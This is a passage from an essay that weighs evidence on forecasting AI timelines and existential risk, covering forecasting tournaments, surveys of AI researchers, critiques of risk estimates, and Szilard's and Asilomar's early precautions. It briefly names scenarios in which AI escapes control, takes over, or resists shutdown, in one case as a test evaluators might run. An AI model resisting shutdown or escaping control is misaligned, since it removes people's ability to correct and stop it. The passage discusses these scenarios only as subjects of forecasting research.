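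Forecasters also rarely said how sure they were, so we can't tell whether someone who was right half the time had claimed to be 50% sure, which would be a good result, or was overconfident and had claimed 90%. Most forecasts have no baseline for comparison, such as a poll of educated people or a simple extrapolation of the trend, so we also can't tell whether the questions were easy. Few forecasters had much reason to try hard, because nobody planned to check their results. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the most famous forecasting exercises ever went back to score them.

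People remember an unrepresentative sample of past forecasts. In 2014 journalists praised Isaac Asimov for predictions he made in 1964, but Kott and Perconti know of no study that has counted his hits and misses. Muehlhauser complains that believers in long-range forecasting list prescient examples, while skeptics list failures.

So the evidence doesn't show whether long-range forecasting can work. Muehlhauser commissioned a follow-up from the researchers behind the 14% figure, and found it hard to learn from too.

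### Nuclear weapons and borders

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided several of these problems by writing precise questions and asking for probabilities. He asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024), after the last 25-year forecasts had come due.

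They used the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the stated probability and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If you give an event a 90% chance and it happens, your score is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. If it doesn't happen, your score is 0.81. The table shows the average scores across all three horizons. The last column shows the score from giving every question the same probability, equal to the share of events that happened, which nobody could have known in advance.

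| Question | Specialists | Others | Same probability for every question |
|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 | about 0.077 |
| Border changes | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.128 |

Expertise improved forecasts about which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not forecasts about border changes. When nuclear specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for other forecasters, so their success didn't come just from predicting that every country would go nuclear. A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, reports that their advantage grew at longer horizons. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, specialists scored 0.97 at distinguishing countries that went nuclear within 25 years from those that didn't, and the others scored 0.89.

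These results are hard to reconcile with the view that nobody can know anything about the world 25 years ahead. The forecasters also spent only about a minute on each country. But Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a reasonable chance of being right, and they admit to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". Only four of the forecasters in 1988 and eleven in 1997 were nuclear specialists, and only three countries on the list became declared nuclear powers.

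Human-level AI resembles nuclear proliferation in that it seems to require large, visible investments by a small number of organizations. But several countries had already built nuclear weapons by 1988, so specialists knew which steps were involved, while AI researchers have no examples of human-level AI to learn from.

The same study shows why it is hard to check forecasts of a catastrophe that hasn't happened. In 1997 the specialists gave an average chance of 11% that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years, and the others gave 18%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out in the first ten years, they would have scored worse. We see only one course of history, so we can't tell from the scores whether 11% was closer to the real risk than 18%. Forecasting tournaments on human extinction face the same problem.

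The Brier score also adds little extra penalty for dismissing a disaster. If the disaster happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance scores 0.98 and one who gave it 10% scores 0.81. Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score for such events, −ln(f), where f is the probability given to what happened. The two forecasters would then score 4.6 and 2.3, so the more dismissive one would do twice as badly.

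### Seventy years of predictions about AI

Early AI researchers were very confident. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave the field its name, suggested that ten scientists could make a significant advance in a single summer on problems such as getting machines to use language or improve themselves. In 1957 Herbert Simon, who had attended the conference, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 he predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

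By 1973, Simon's optimism was not typical of the field. In a poll published that year, the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long it would take to build a computer with the intelligence of an adult human (reprinted in Müller and Bostrom, 2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*). Only 1% answered ten years and 17% twenty, while 19% answered fifty and 25% more than fifty. The largest group, who answered more than fifty, hasn't been proved wrong.

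For their 2012 paper *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. They reported that expert predictions contradicted each other considerably and were indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and from past predictions that had failed. Experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that AI was 15 to 25 years away.

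People still cite Armstrong and Sotala (2012) as proof that AI experts know no more than anyone else about when AI will arrive, but the study's comparison of experts with non-experts was mistaken. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the mistake to a spreadsheet that was badly constructed and misread, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The main clue was that their public dataset doesn't record who was an expert. The correction doesn't show that experts predict better than non-experts, but it removes the study's evidence that they don't. It also doesn't change the fact that experts disagree with each other, and when two people predict very different dates, at most one can be right.

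The many failed forecasts show that people can feel confident about a date without good grounds, but they are much weaker evidence that people who now expect AI in 20 years are wrong. If human-level AI arrives in 2040, everyone who said "20 years" between 1956 and about 2010 will have been wrong, and people who said it around 2020 will have been right. If it arrives in 2200, all of them will have been wrong, but the record up to now would look the same.

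Published dates may also tend to be too early. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* gives two reasons: optimists are more likely to become AI experts, and optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. It still describes predictions about AI as "potentially fairly informative", though less reliable than many other kinds.

Many people have also underestimated how soon a technology would arrive or how far it would go. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that men wouldn't fly for fifty years, and two years later the brothers flew. Armstrong's *AI prediction case study 1* opens with a Boeing engineer's claim that nobody would ever build a plane bigger than one that held ten people. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut thought it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at the board game Go, but nineteen years later a program beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's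 best players. Wright's mistake is the most worrying for anyone who expects a timely warning, because hardly anybody knew more about flying machines than he did.

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh studied five cases, including the Dartmouth conference and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's criticism of AI. They concluded that experts are generally overconfident and that predictions of every kind should be stated with more uncertainty. That applies to sceptics as much as to enthusiasts. At a 2006 meeting for the Dartmouth conference's fiftieth anniversary, 41% of survey respondents said machines would never be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would take more than fifty years.

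More recent forecasters have usually given probabilities, which are easier to score. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Of the 549 people they invited, 170 replied. The median answers were a 10% chance by 2022, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. No machine could do most jobs in 2022, but this is weak evidence about the forecast's accuracy because the forecast gave that outcome a 90% chance. It will take decades to find out whether the other two dates were accurate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 report for RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

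### Trends, dates and effects

Long-range forecasts have been most accurate when they predicted that a technology would exist by a distant deadline, especially if it extended a visible trend. Computing has been the easiest field to forecast this way, which gives some support to people who expect AI to keep improving. But forecasting human-level AI also requires knowing how far along the trend it lies. A forecaster in 1967 could correctly predict cheap, powerful computers with no idea how powerful a computer must be to understand a story.

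Predicted dates have a much worse record. Suppose somebody says in 2026 that human-level AI will arrive in 2046. If her forecast is as reliable as the long-range ones that Fye and colleagues scored, there is only a 14% chance that it will arrive between 2040 and 2052. It might come sooner, later or never. AI may not be typical of the technologies in that study, so the exact figure doesn't mean much, but anyone who plans around a single year, or on AI being a century away, is taking a big risk.

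We know least about how well people predict the social effects of technology, because the larger studies mostly scored whether something existed or happened. Kott and Perconti deliberately ignored whether armies would want the weapons, since that depends on politics. But demand often matters a great deal. Kahn and Wiener were wrong about excavating with nuclear explosives because hardly anyone would accept the fallout, even though engineers had already shown that it was possible. They were right about cheap worldwide communication, but that forecast didn't cover its effects on newspapers or elections.

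The first premise of the prematurity argument is therefore too sweeping if it means that nobody can say anything useful about technology 25 years ahead. It is much more plausible as a claim about predicting dates, and it may well be true of predicting social effects. We can't learn from past forecasts how well people can predict what a superintelligent machine would do, and that behavior matters more to Bostrom's argument than any date.

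## What forecasting tournaments and expert surveys show about AI risk

The forecasters in Philip Tetlock's study of nuclear weapons and borders judged kinds of events that had happened before. In 2022, Tetlock and his colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute asked people about human extinction, which has never happened, and about AI as a possible cause. Their Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October, shortly before ChatGPT came out. According to Williams, who co-wrote an institute post about it, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part. Superforecasters are people who were highly accurate on earlier forecasting questions, mostly short-term ones about politics and economics. The experts worked on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other dangers.

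### How the tournament worked

In four stages, participants made their own forecasts, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade each other in teams. The institute gave prizes for good written arguments because it wanted to know whether people who disagreed about the danger could change each other's minds.

The tournament couldn't reward accurate forecasts of extinction after the event, because nobody would be alive to receive the prize. For questions about years after 2030, it used a method called reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own probabilities and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and they were scored on how accurate those predictions about others were. The idea is that if you don't know what other people will say, your best strategy is to work out the true answer and assume that other careful people will come close to it.

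Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested the method on questions that did have answers. They randomly assigned some forecasters to predict other people's forecasts and others to predict the outcomes, and the two groups were equally accurate. But the method works only if careful thought brings people closer to the truth and if they have no easier way to guess what others will say.

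Neither condition clearly holds for human extinction. In another post written with the institute, Hadshar reports that superforecasters got better reciprocal scores than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They may have already known each other's opinions, as they are a fairly small group who spend a lot of time discussing forecasts. It is therefore hard to interpret the finding that, among both superforecasters and experts, the people with the best reciprocal scores thought extinction less likely.

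### The estimates

In the tournament, extinction meant a fall in the world's population to below 5,000, and a catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The table gives the median forecasts for AI from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
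| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by AI, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Members of each group also disagreed widely with one another. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. A quarter of the superforecasters put it at 1% or more, and another quarter put it close to zero.

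The superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction from AI amounts to about 30 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion, and they don't seem to have concluded that it is too early to worry. When the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among the various risks, both they and the experts gave AI the largest share. The one exception came after the tournament, when superforecasters imagined dividing $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these risks and put nuclear weapons first and AI second.

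The experts' 3% may not represent what AI experts in general think. Readers who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed to figures in the full report. About 42% of all the experts had been to a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which many people worry about AI, compared with 9% of superforecasters. 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. The announcement also says that people who gave higher estimates for AI tended to give higher ones for pandemics and nuclear war, so some of the disagreement about AI is probably about how dangerous the world is in general.

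### Why so few people changed their minds

After four months of discussion, neither side had changed the other's views much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if the participants had weighed the evidence methodically, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and do so more when nobody will soon prove them wrong. In line with this, the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

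Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried than most, blamed the format. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes his account, in which he says the organizers encouraged people to spread their attention over so many questions that they never examined the important ones thoroughly. He didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, and he said many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before. McCluskey persuaded one person that AI might be able to understand causality, but thought that person probably had other objections they never discussed.

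If the format was to blame, more time and fewer questions should have helped. In April and May 2023 the institute tried this with 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and by other effective altruists. Both groups spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls, and by the end each could summarize the other's arguments well.

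The sceptics and the concerned group still hardly converged. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, reports that the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, but half of the six who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI after the release of GPT-4. An existential catastrophe here meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

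The participants also looked for questions with answers by 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could operate on its own and resist attempts to shut it down. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

It is hard for any single question to do much better, as an example from the study illustrates. Suppose somebody puts the risk at 25% and thinks there is a one in five chance of good news that would lower her estimate to 6.2%. If the good news doesn't come, she should raise her estimate to only 29.7%, because

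0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

So the most likely result of waiting until 2030 is that she becomes slightly more worried. People who wait for evidence before deciding whether to worry may wait years and learn very little.

### Whether they disagree about the danger or the date

The two sides disagreed much less about the distant future. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years was 30%, and the concerned group's was 40%. Severe harm included extinction, the loss of half the population, and average self-rated well-being falling below 4 out of 10.

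The institute's survey after the 2022 tournament had already shown signs of this. Some of its questions were based on the assumption that AGI would exist by 2070. AGI here roughly means cheap AI that can fully replace human labour.

| Median chance of human extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% | 9 |
| By 2100, if AGI exists by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
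| By 2200, if AGI exists by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |

The first row differs slightly from the main results because it covers only people who answered the later survey. That survey's questions about AGI also didn't specify the cause of extinction. The gap between superforecasters and experts shrinks at later dates. Many superforecasters seem to think AI could eventually be very dangerous but would take longer to kill everyone than the experts expect.

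The sceptics in the 2023 study didn't treat their estimates of the risk this century as a reason to relax. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another said that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. Robin Hanson, by contrast, could accept a 30% chance of severe harm within a thousand years and still advise waiting, if most of the danger lay centuries away.

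Their remaining disagreement was largely about what to compare AI with. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, so they thought it would be extraordinary for everyone to die within a few decades. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and was more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, such as Bostrom's. Neither starting point came from evidence about AI systems, which helps to explain why new evidence of that kind changed people's views so little.

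### The case against using the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore all these estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that forecasters can justify a probability by pointing to similar past cases, deriving it from a theory, or showing that their earlier forecasts were accurate. They think none of these works for extinction caused by AI.

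Human extinction caused by AI has no obvious reference class. People have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but we can't tell from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it.

Plenty of data might not be enough either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal cites a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, in which the number of deaths follows a regular mathematical pattern. Extending the pattern to the death of everyone on Earth gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists will cause human extinction in the next 50 years. But titotal doesn't take this figure seriously, because a very slight deviation from the pattern could make it a thousand times smaller.

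Astronomers can use theory to estimate how often a huge asteroid will hit Earth, because they have recorded thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency of impacts relates to asteroid size. Nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop.

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that forecasters' track records can't show whether they exaggerate very small risks. Forecaster F always gives the true probability of an event. Forecaster G does the same, but never goes below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts it would take to be 95% sure of seeing F outscore G.

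Call G's minimum ε, so that ε = 0.01. It makes a difference for only a fraction ε of events. For those events, F's average advantage is of order ε under the logarithmic score and ε² under the Brier score. Averaged over all events, the advantage is therefore of order ε² or ε³, which is 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁶. Luck has a far bigger effect. With N forecasts, the random error in an average score is about √(0.1/N), which has to be much smaller than F's advantage. The number of forecasts needed is therefore of order

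1/ε⁴ = 10⁸ for the logarithmic score, and
1/ε⁶ = 10¹² for the Brier score.

At one forecast a second, the first would take about three years and the second about 32,000.

These figures overstate the difficulty, because Narayanan and Kapoor assume that F and G judge different events. If both judged the same events, their scores would be identical whenever the true probability was above 1%, so most of the luck would cancel out. Roughly 100,000 forecasts would then be enough under either score, or about 1,000 if F and G judged only events with a true probability below 1%.

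The lack of events comparable to superintelligence is a much more serious obstacle to judging forecasters of AI risk than the number of forecasts. Given enough time, a researcher could collect a thousand forecasts of rare events, but they would have to be about things like freak storms and plane crashes, and someone who is good at predicting those may know nothing about superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point with the example of a forecaster who has a superb record on elections and announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year.

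### Whether unreliable means too high

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People often become AI researchers because they think AI can change the world, and worry about AI may draw people into forecasting. They argue that the logarithmic score pushes estimates up too, because it imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives a probability of zero to something that then happens. A forecaster who is unsure therefore has a reason to choose a number near the top of her range.

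This last argument is weaker than it looks. Suppose you are 90% sure that the chance of extinction is one in a million, but think there is a 10% chance that it is really 5%. Your expected logarithmic score is highest if you report the average, 0.5%, even though you think one in a million is much more likely to be right. But 0.5% is also the right number to use in an expected-value calculation, because one in a million would leave out nearly all of the risk you believe exists.

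There is better evidence that the estimates are unstable. The Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same sample examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked them to complete the phrase "1-in-X". Their median estimate, as titotal reports, was 1 in 30 million, or 600,000 times lower. Superforecasters and experts are more used to thinking about small probabilities, so the wording probably affects them less. But even a thirtyfold drop would lower the experts' estimate from 3% to 0.1%.

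None of this shows that the true risk is low. An estimate of 0.003% would be no easier to justify than one of 3%. One reader raised this objection in a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, asking how they could be confident that restricting AI development was unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that forecasters might underestimate the danger. They set this possibility aside because advocates use high estimates to argue for laws that limit people's freedom, and they think anyone who calls for such laws has to justify the estimates. But someone deciding whether to study the problem has to take seriously that the estimates could be too low as well as too high.

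People who make such forecasts reply that we can't avoid estimating, because "negligible" and "not urgent" are estimates too, and people understand them differently. Numbers also make contradictions easier to catch. Suppose a sceptic says the risk is one in a million, but admits there is a 1% chance that new evidence or events will lead her to raise it to one in a thousand by 2030. Since 1% of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, her estimate today should be at least ten times higher than she says.

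Forecasters also say it is useful to see how estimates change. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the probability that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, about two weeks before the invasion. But those forecasters had new evidence every day, and everybody soon found out who was right. Estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI might rise just as quickly because of a frightening news story, and no one could tell whether the new estimates were more accurate.

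### What the first results show

Narayanan and Kapoor are happier with forecasts of what AI will be able to do, since people can check them. By 2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, including several about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened. Three of the AI questions concerned tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. The fourth was when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school students. AI reached that level in July 2025.

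| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. It is safer to count the four results as one large surprise, or perhaps two, because faster progress in language models than almost anyone expected would have affected all of them. If the questions were independent, the results would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, the product of the four ratios between the experts' probabilities and the superforecasters'.

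Both groups, by contrast, expected too much progress in climate technology. By 2024, machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air were capturing 0.01 million tonnes a year, whereas the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Green hydrogen also cost much more than either group had predicted, and the experts were again further off. Perhaps experts tend to expect fast progress in their own field, which happened to be right for AI.

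Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both easily beat the educated members of the public, but individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't clearly beat the rule either. Most of the questions were about slow changes and unlikely events, which suit simple rules.

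The results seriously weaken one version of the view that it is too early to worry. In 2022 a person could point out that the best forecasters in the world thought AI was overhyped, but those forecasters were wrong on the questions we can check. Anyone whose low estimate of the danger depended on slow progress should raise it.

But we can't tell from these results whether 3% or 0.38% is the better estimate of extinction. Someone can correctly predict when a machine will solve Olympiad problems without knowing what goals it will have or whether people could stop it. Even if the benchmark results convinced superforecasters that AGI would certainly exist by 2070, their answers to the survey after the tournament suggest that their median chance of extinction by 2100 would rise only to 1%. That is half of what the experts in that survey said without assuming AGI. The institute also found no significant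 correlation between how accurate people were on the 38 questions and how dangerous they thought AI was.

More of the forecasts can be checked in 2030. For example, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists, while experts gave 9%. The result will be further evidence of which group better understands the pace of AI progress, but not of which better understands the danger.

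Forecasts of human-level AI can look more impressive when the question sets a low bar. When Narayanan and Kapoor were writing, more than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. The question counted success in graduate-level exams in mathematics, physics and computer science as matching human intelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% but thought the definition was too weak for the forecast to matter much for policy.

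### What surveys of AI researchers add

Surveys reach far more AI researchers than a tournament can, but the people who answer them usually spend much less time on each question. The research group AI Impacts has repeatedly asked researchers when machines will be able to do every task better than human workers. Sarma and colleagues report that the median answer moved 13 years earlier in just one year, from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The size of this change suggests that language models had surprised many researchers as much as they surprised the tournament's forecasters, and that another surprise could easily move the date again.

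AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation. In 2023 the median answer was 2116, 69 years later than the date for every task. Since occupations are made up of tasks, the two dates should be close together. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to full automation also requiring businesses to adopt the technology, but AI Impacts told people to consider whether automation would be feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. More likely, people picture different things when they read "task" and "occupation", and few had a settled view about either.

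The same survey gives someone who believes the 2047 date good reason to want serious preparation now, while someone who believes the 2116 date could reasonably follow Hanson and wait. Smaller wording changes that kept the same definition moved the dates by another 10 to 15 years. But both medians became earlier between the two surveys, with the one for occupations falling from 2164 to 2116, and this shared direction is better evidence than either date. Sarma and colleagues add that prediction markets and models based on trends in computing power have also moved earlier, and now point to the 2030s.

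Donald Michie asked computer scientists about the risk of machines taking over human affairs in a poll published in 1973, long before any of these surveys. About half of those who answered the question called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. So a large minority took the danger seriously even when most experts thought human-level AI was a long way off.

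Müller and Bostrom's survey from 2012 and 2013 shows how much the results depend on who answers. They asked people to assume that machines would one day be able to do most human jobs, and to estimate how good or bad the long-run result would be. The average probability of an existential catastrophe was 18%, but they also report separate figures for the groups they approached.

| Group | Share who replied | Average chance of existential catastrophe |
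|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 49% | 18% |
| Conferences on AGI | 65% | 24% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 10% | 6% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29% | 8% |

Müller and Bostrom had organized or hosted the conferences in the first two rows, and people from those conferences replied more often and worried more. The AGI conferences alone supplied 72 of the 170 responses. Weighting each group equally would lower the average from 18% to 14%.

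People who didn't reply could matter even more. Researchers who worry about AI may be more willing to fill in a survey about it, a criticism AI Impacts has also faced. In the Greek association, 26 of about 250 members answered. If all the others thought there was no risk, the average for the whole association would be 0.6% instead of 6%. That assumption is extreme, but the survey can't rule it out. The members who didn't answer may have thought the question was silly, or they may just have been busy.

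## Early warnings about other technologies

Earlier warnings about other technologies give some idea of whether it is worthwhile to act on a danger that people barely understand, which surveys can't show. If the second premise of the prematurity argument is right, we would expect that people who acted before they understood a danger well wasted their effort or did harm.

In 2015 Katja Grace looked for such cases on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that works on risks from AI. She asked Alexander Berger of GiveWell why preparing for AI looked unpromising to him, and turned their discussion into a checklist of features to look for (Grace 2015, *The Asilomar Conference*). In a matching case, the danger is new and complicated to predict, and few eminent scientists are worried about it. The precautions are of little use if the danger isn't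 real, and people get little feedback on whether they work. People also start preparing at least fifteen years ahead.

Past efforts that fit this description are hard to find. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) lists only four. Three are things the physicist Leo Szilard did about nuclear weapons, and the fourth is a 1914 novel in which H. G. Wells imagined such weapons.

### Szilard and the nuclear chain reaction

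On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting of British scientists that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine". Newspapers as far away as New Zealand reported the remark, for example in the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933). Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) points out that Rutherford was discussing firing protons at atoms with an accelerator, which is a hopeless way to produce energy, though people often tell the story as an example of how wrong an expert can be. The historian John Jenkin suspects that Rutherford foresaw a terrible weapon and played down the idea of atomic power on purpose.

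Szilard, a Hungarian who had just fled Germany, was in London that year. He realized that if a neutron hit an atom and made it release two neutrons, each of those could hit another atom, and so on. The number of reactions would double at every step, so 67 steps would turn one reaction into more than 10²⁰. He patented the idea in 1934 and asked the War Office to keep it secret. It refused, but in 1936 the Admiralty agreed, after Szilard warned that the process might lead to bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones.

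Szilard didn't know of any material that would sustain the chain reaction he patented. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, explains that the patent assumed a process nobody had observed. Szilard wanted to start testing with iridium, which is fifteen places away from uranium in the periodic table, and some of the particles he proposed aren't stable. The historian Weart writes in *Scientists with a secret* that leading British physicists thought Szilard's chain reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the versions he had in mind at the time. Szilard complained in 1935 that action would seem "premature" to many people until it was too late.

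Szilard's critics had good reasons, but within four years chemists in Berlin discovered the process he needed. In December 1938 they found that neutrons can split uranium, a process called fission. Wellerstein calls Szilard "half-crank and half-visionary" and sees no good reason why anyone in 1934 should have thought his idea would work.

Szilard's patent achieved very little. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarizes Grace's study of Szilard, says that the patent neither hid the idea nor brought it to the military's attention, and that it isn't clear which he intended. Wellerstein thinks it helped mostly by keeping Szilard interested, so that he saw at once what fission might mean. But that advantage didn't last, because others soon had the same idea. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) reports that once the news of fission was out, three other physicists independently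 realized that a chain reaction was possible, all within about a week.

Szilard might also have done harm if he had succeeded early. Physics World's *Leo Szilard the physicist who envisaged nuclear weapons* reports that he was later glad he hadn't begun his search for a chain reaction in Britain, because the work might have given Germany the bomb first.

Szilard's years of worrying had given him a plan. In 1935 he had proposed that physicists in a few friendly countries share dangerous results only with each other. In early 1939 he put this to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who answered "Nuts!" Fermi thought a chain reaction was unlikely. Szilard later recalled that both of them wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down the possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions. People today often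 disagree about AI in the same way.

Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay publication, and physicists in Britain and elsewhere in America said they would cooperate. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused. They believed in open science, didn't want rivals to publish first, and thought that nuclear power stations would come long before any bomb. They also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact whose only visible supporters were two refugees, Szilard and a friend. In April 1939 they published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. It was too high, but it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

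Secrecy worked better in 1940. Fermi had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor, and a senior colleague persuaded him not to publish. German scientists got this measurement wrong, gave up on carbon, and spent the war short of the rare heavy water they needed instead. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's result might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

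Ord's account gives some reason to doubt how much the secrecy achieved. Soviet physicists published a correct result on carbon in a leading American journal in 1940, and the countries that could have used it don't seem to have noticed. Szilard also persuaded a Princeton physicist to hold back a paper on the plutonium route to a bomb, which turned out to be the easiest, but the Germans worked out the same idea within about two months. Soviet scientists even guessed that America was working on a bomb because the names of prominent physicists had disappeared from the journals.

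MIRI concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project but may not have mattered much, since the Germans fell far behind for other reasons. The letter that he and Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939 seems to have mattered less than people think. It led to a committee with a small budget, and Wellerstein traces the bomb programme itself to a British report that reached American scientists in 1941.

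Szilard was right about one of the most important technologies of the century, but his warnings had only a modest effect. This partly supports the second premise, because his measures did little until the discovery of fission let him replace the wrong mechanism with the right one.

### Recombinant DNA

In 1972 Paul Berg and his colleagues at Stanford joined DNA from a cancer-causing virus to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. They planned to put the combined DNA into living bacteria. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, thought this was dangerous. Berg was rather annoyed, but he talked to colleagues and put the experiment on hold.

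The next year, Herbert Boyer described a method that made such work far easier and could combine DNA from any two organisms. In July 1974 a committee led by Berg and including Baltimore published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter asking biologists to postpone certain experiments until somebody had tried to evaluate the hazards. As far as Grace could tell, everyone complied, although nothing forced them to.

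Biologists met from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar in California to decide how to proceed with recombinant DNA research (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*). Delaying the research would have held back methods that, according to the *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975), promised to revolutionize molecular biology, though they had no practical use yet. The biologists agreed that research should continue under rules that grew stricter with the apparent risk, and that a few experiments shouldn't happen at all. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the work in America, then made its version of these rules a condition of funding.

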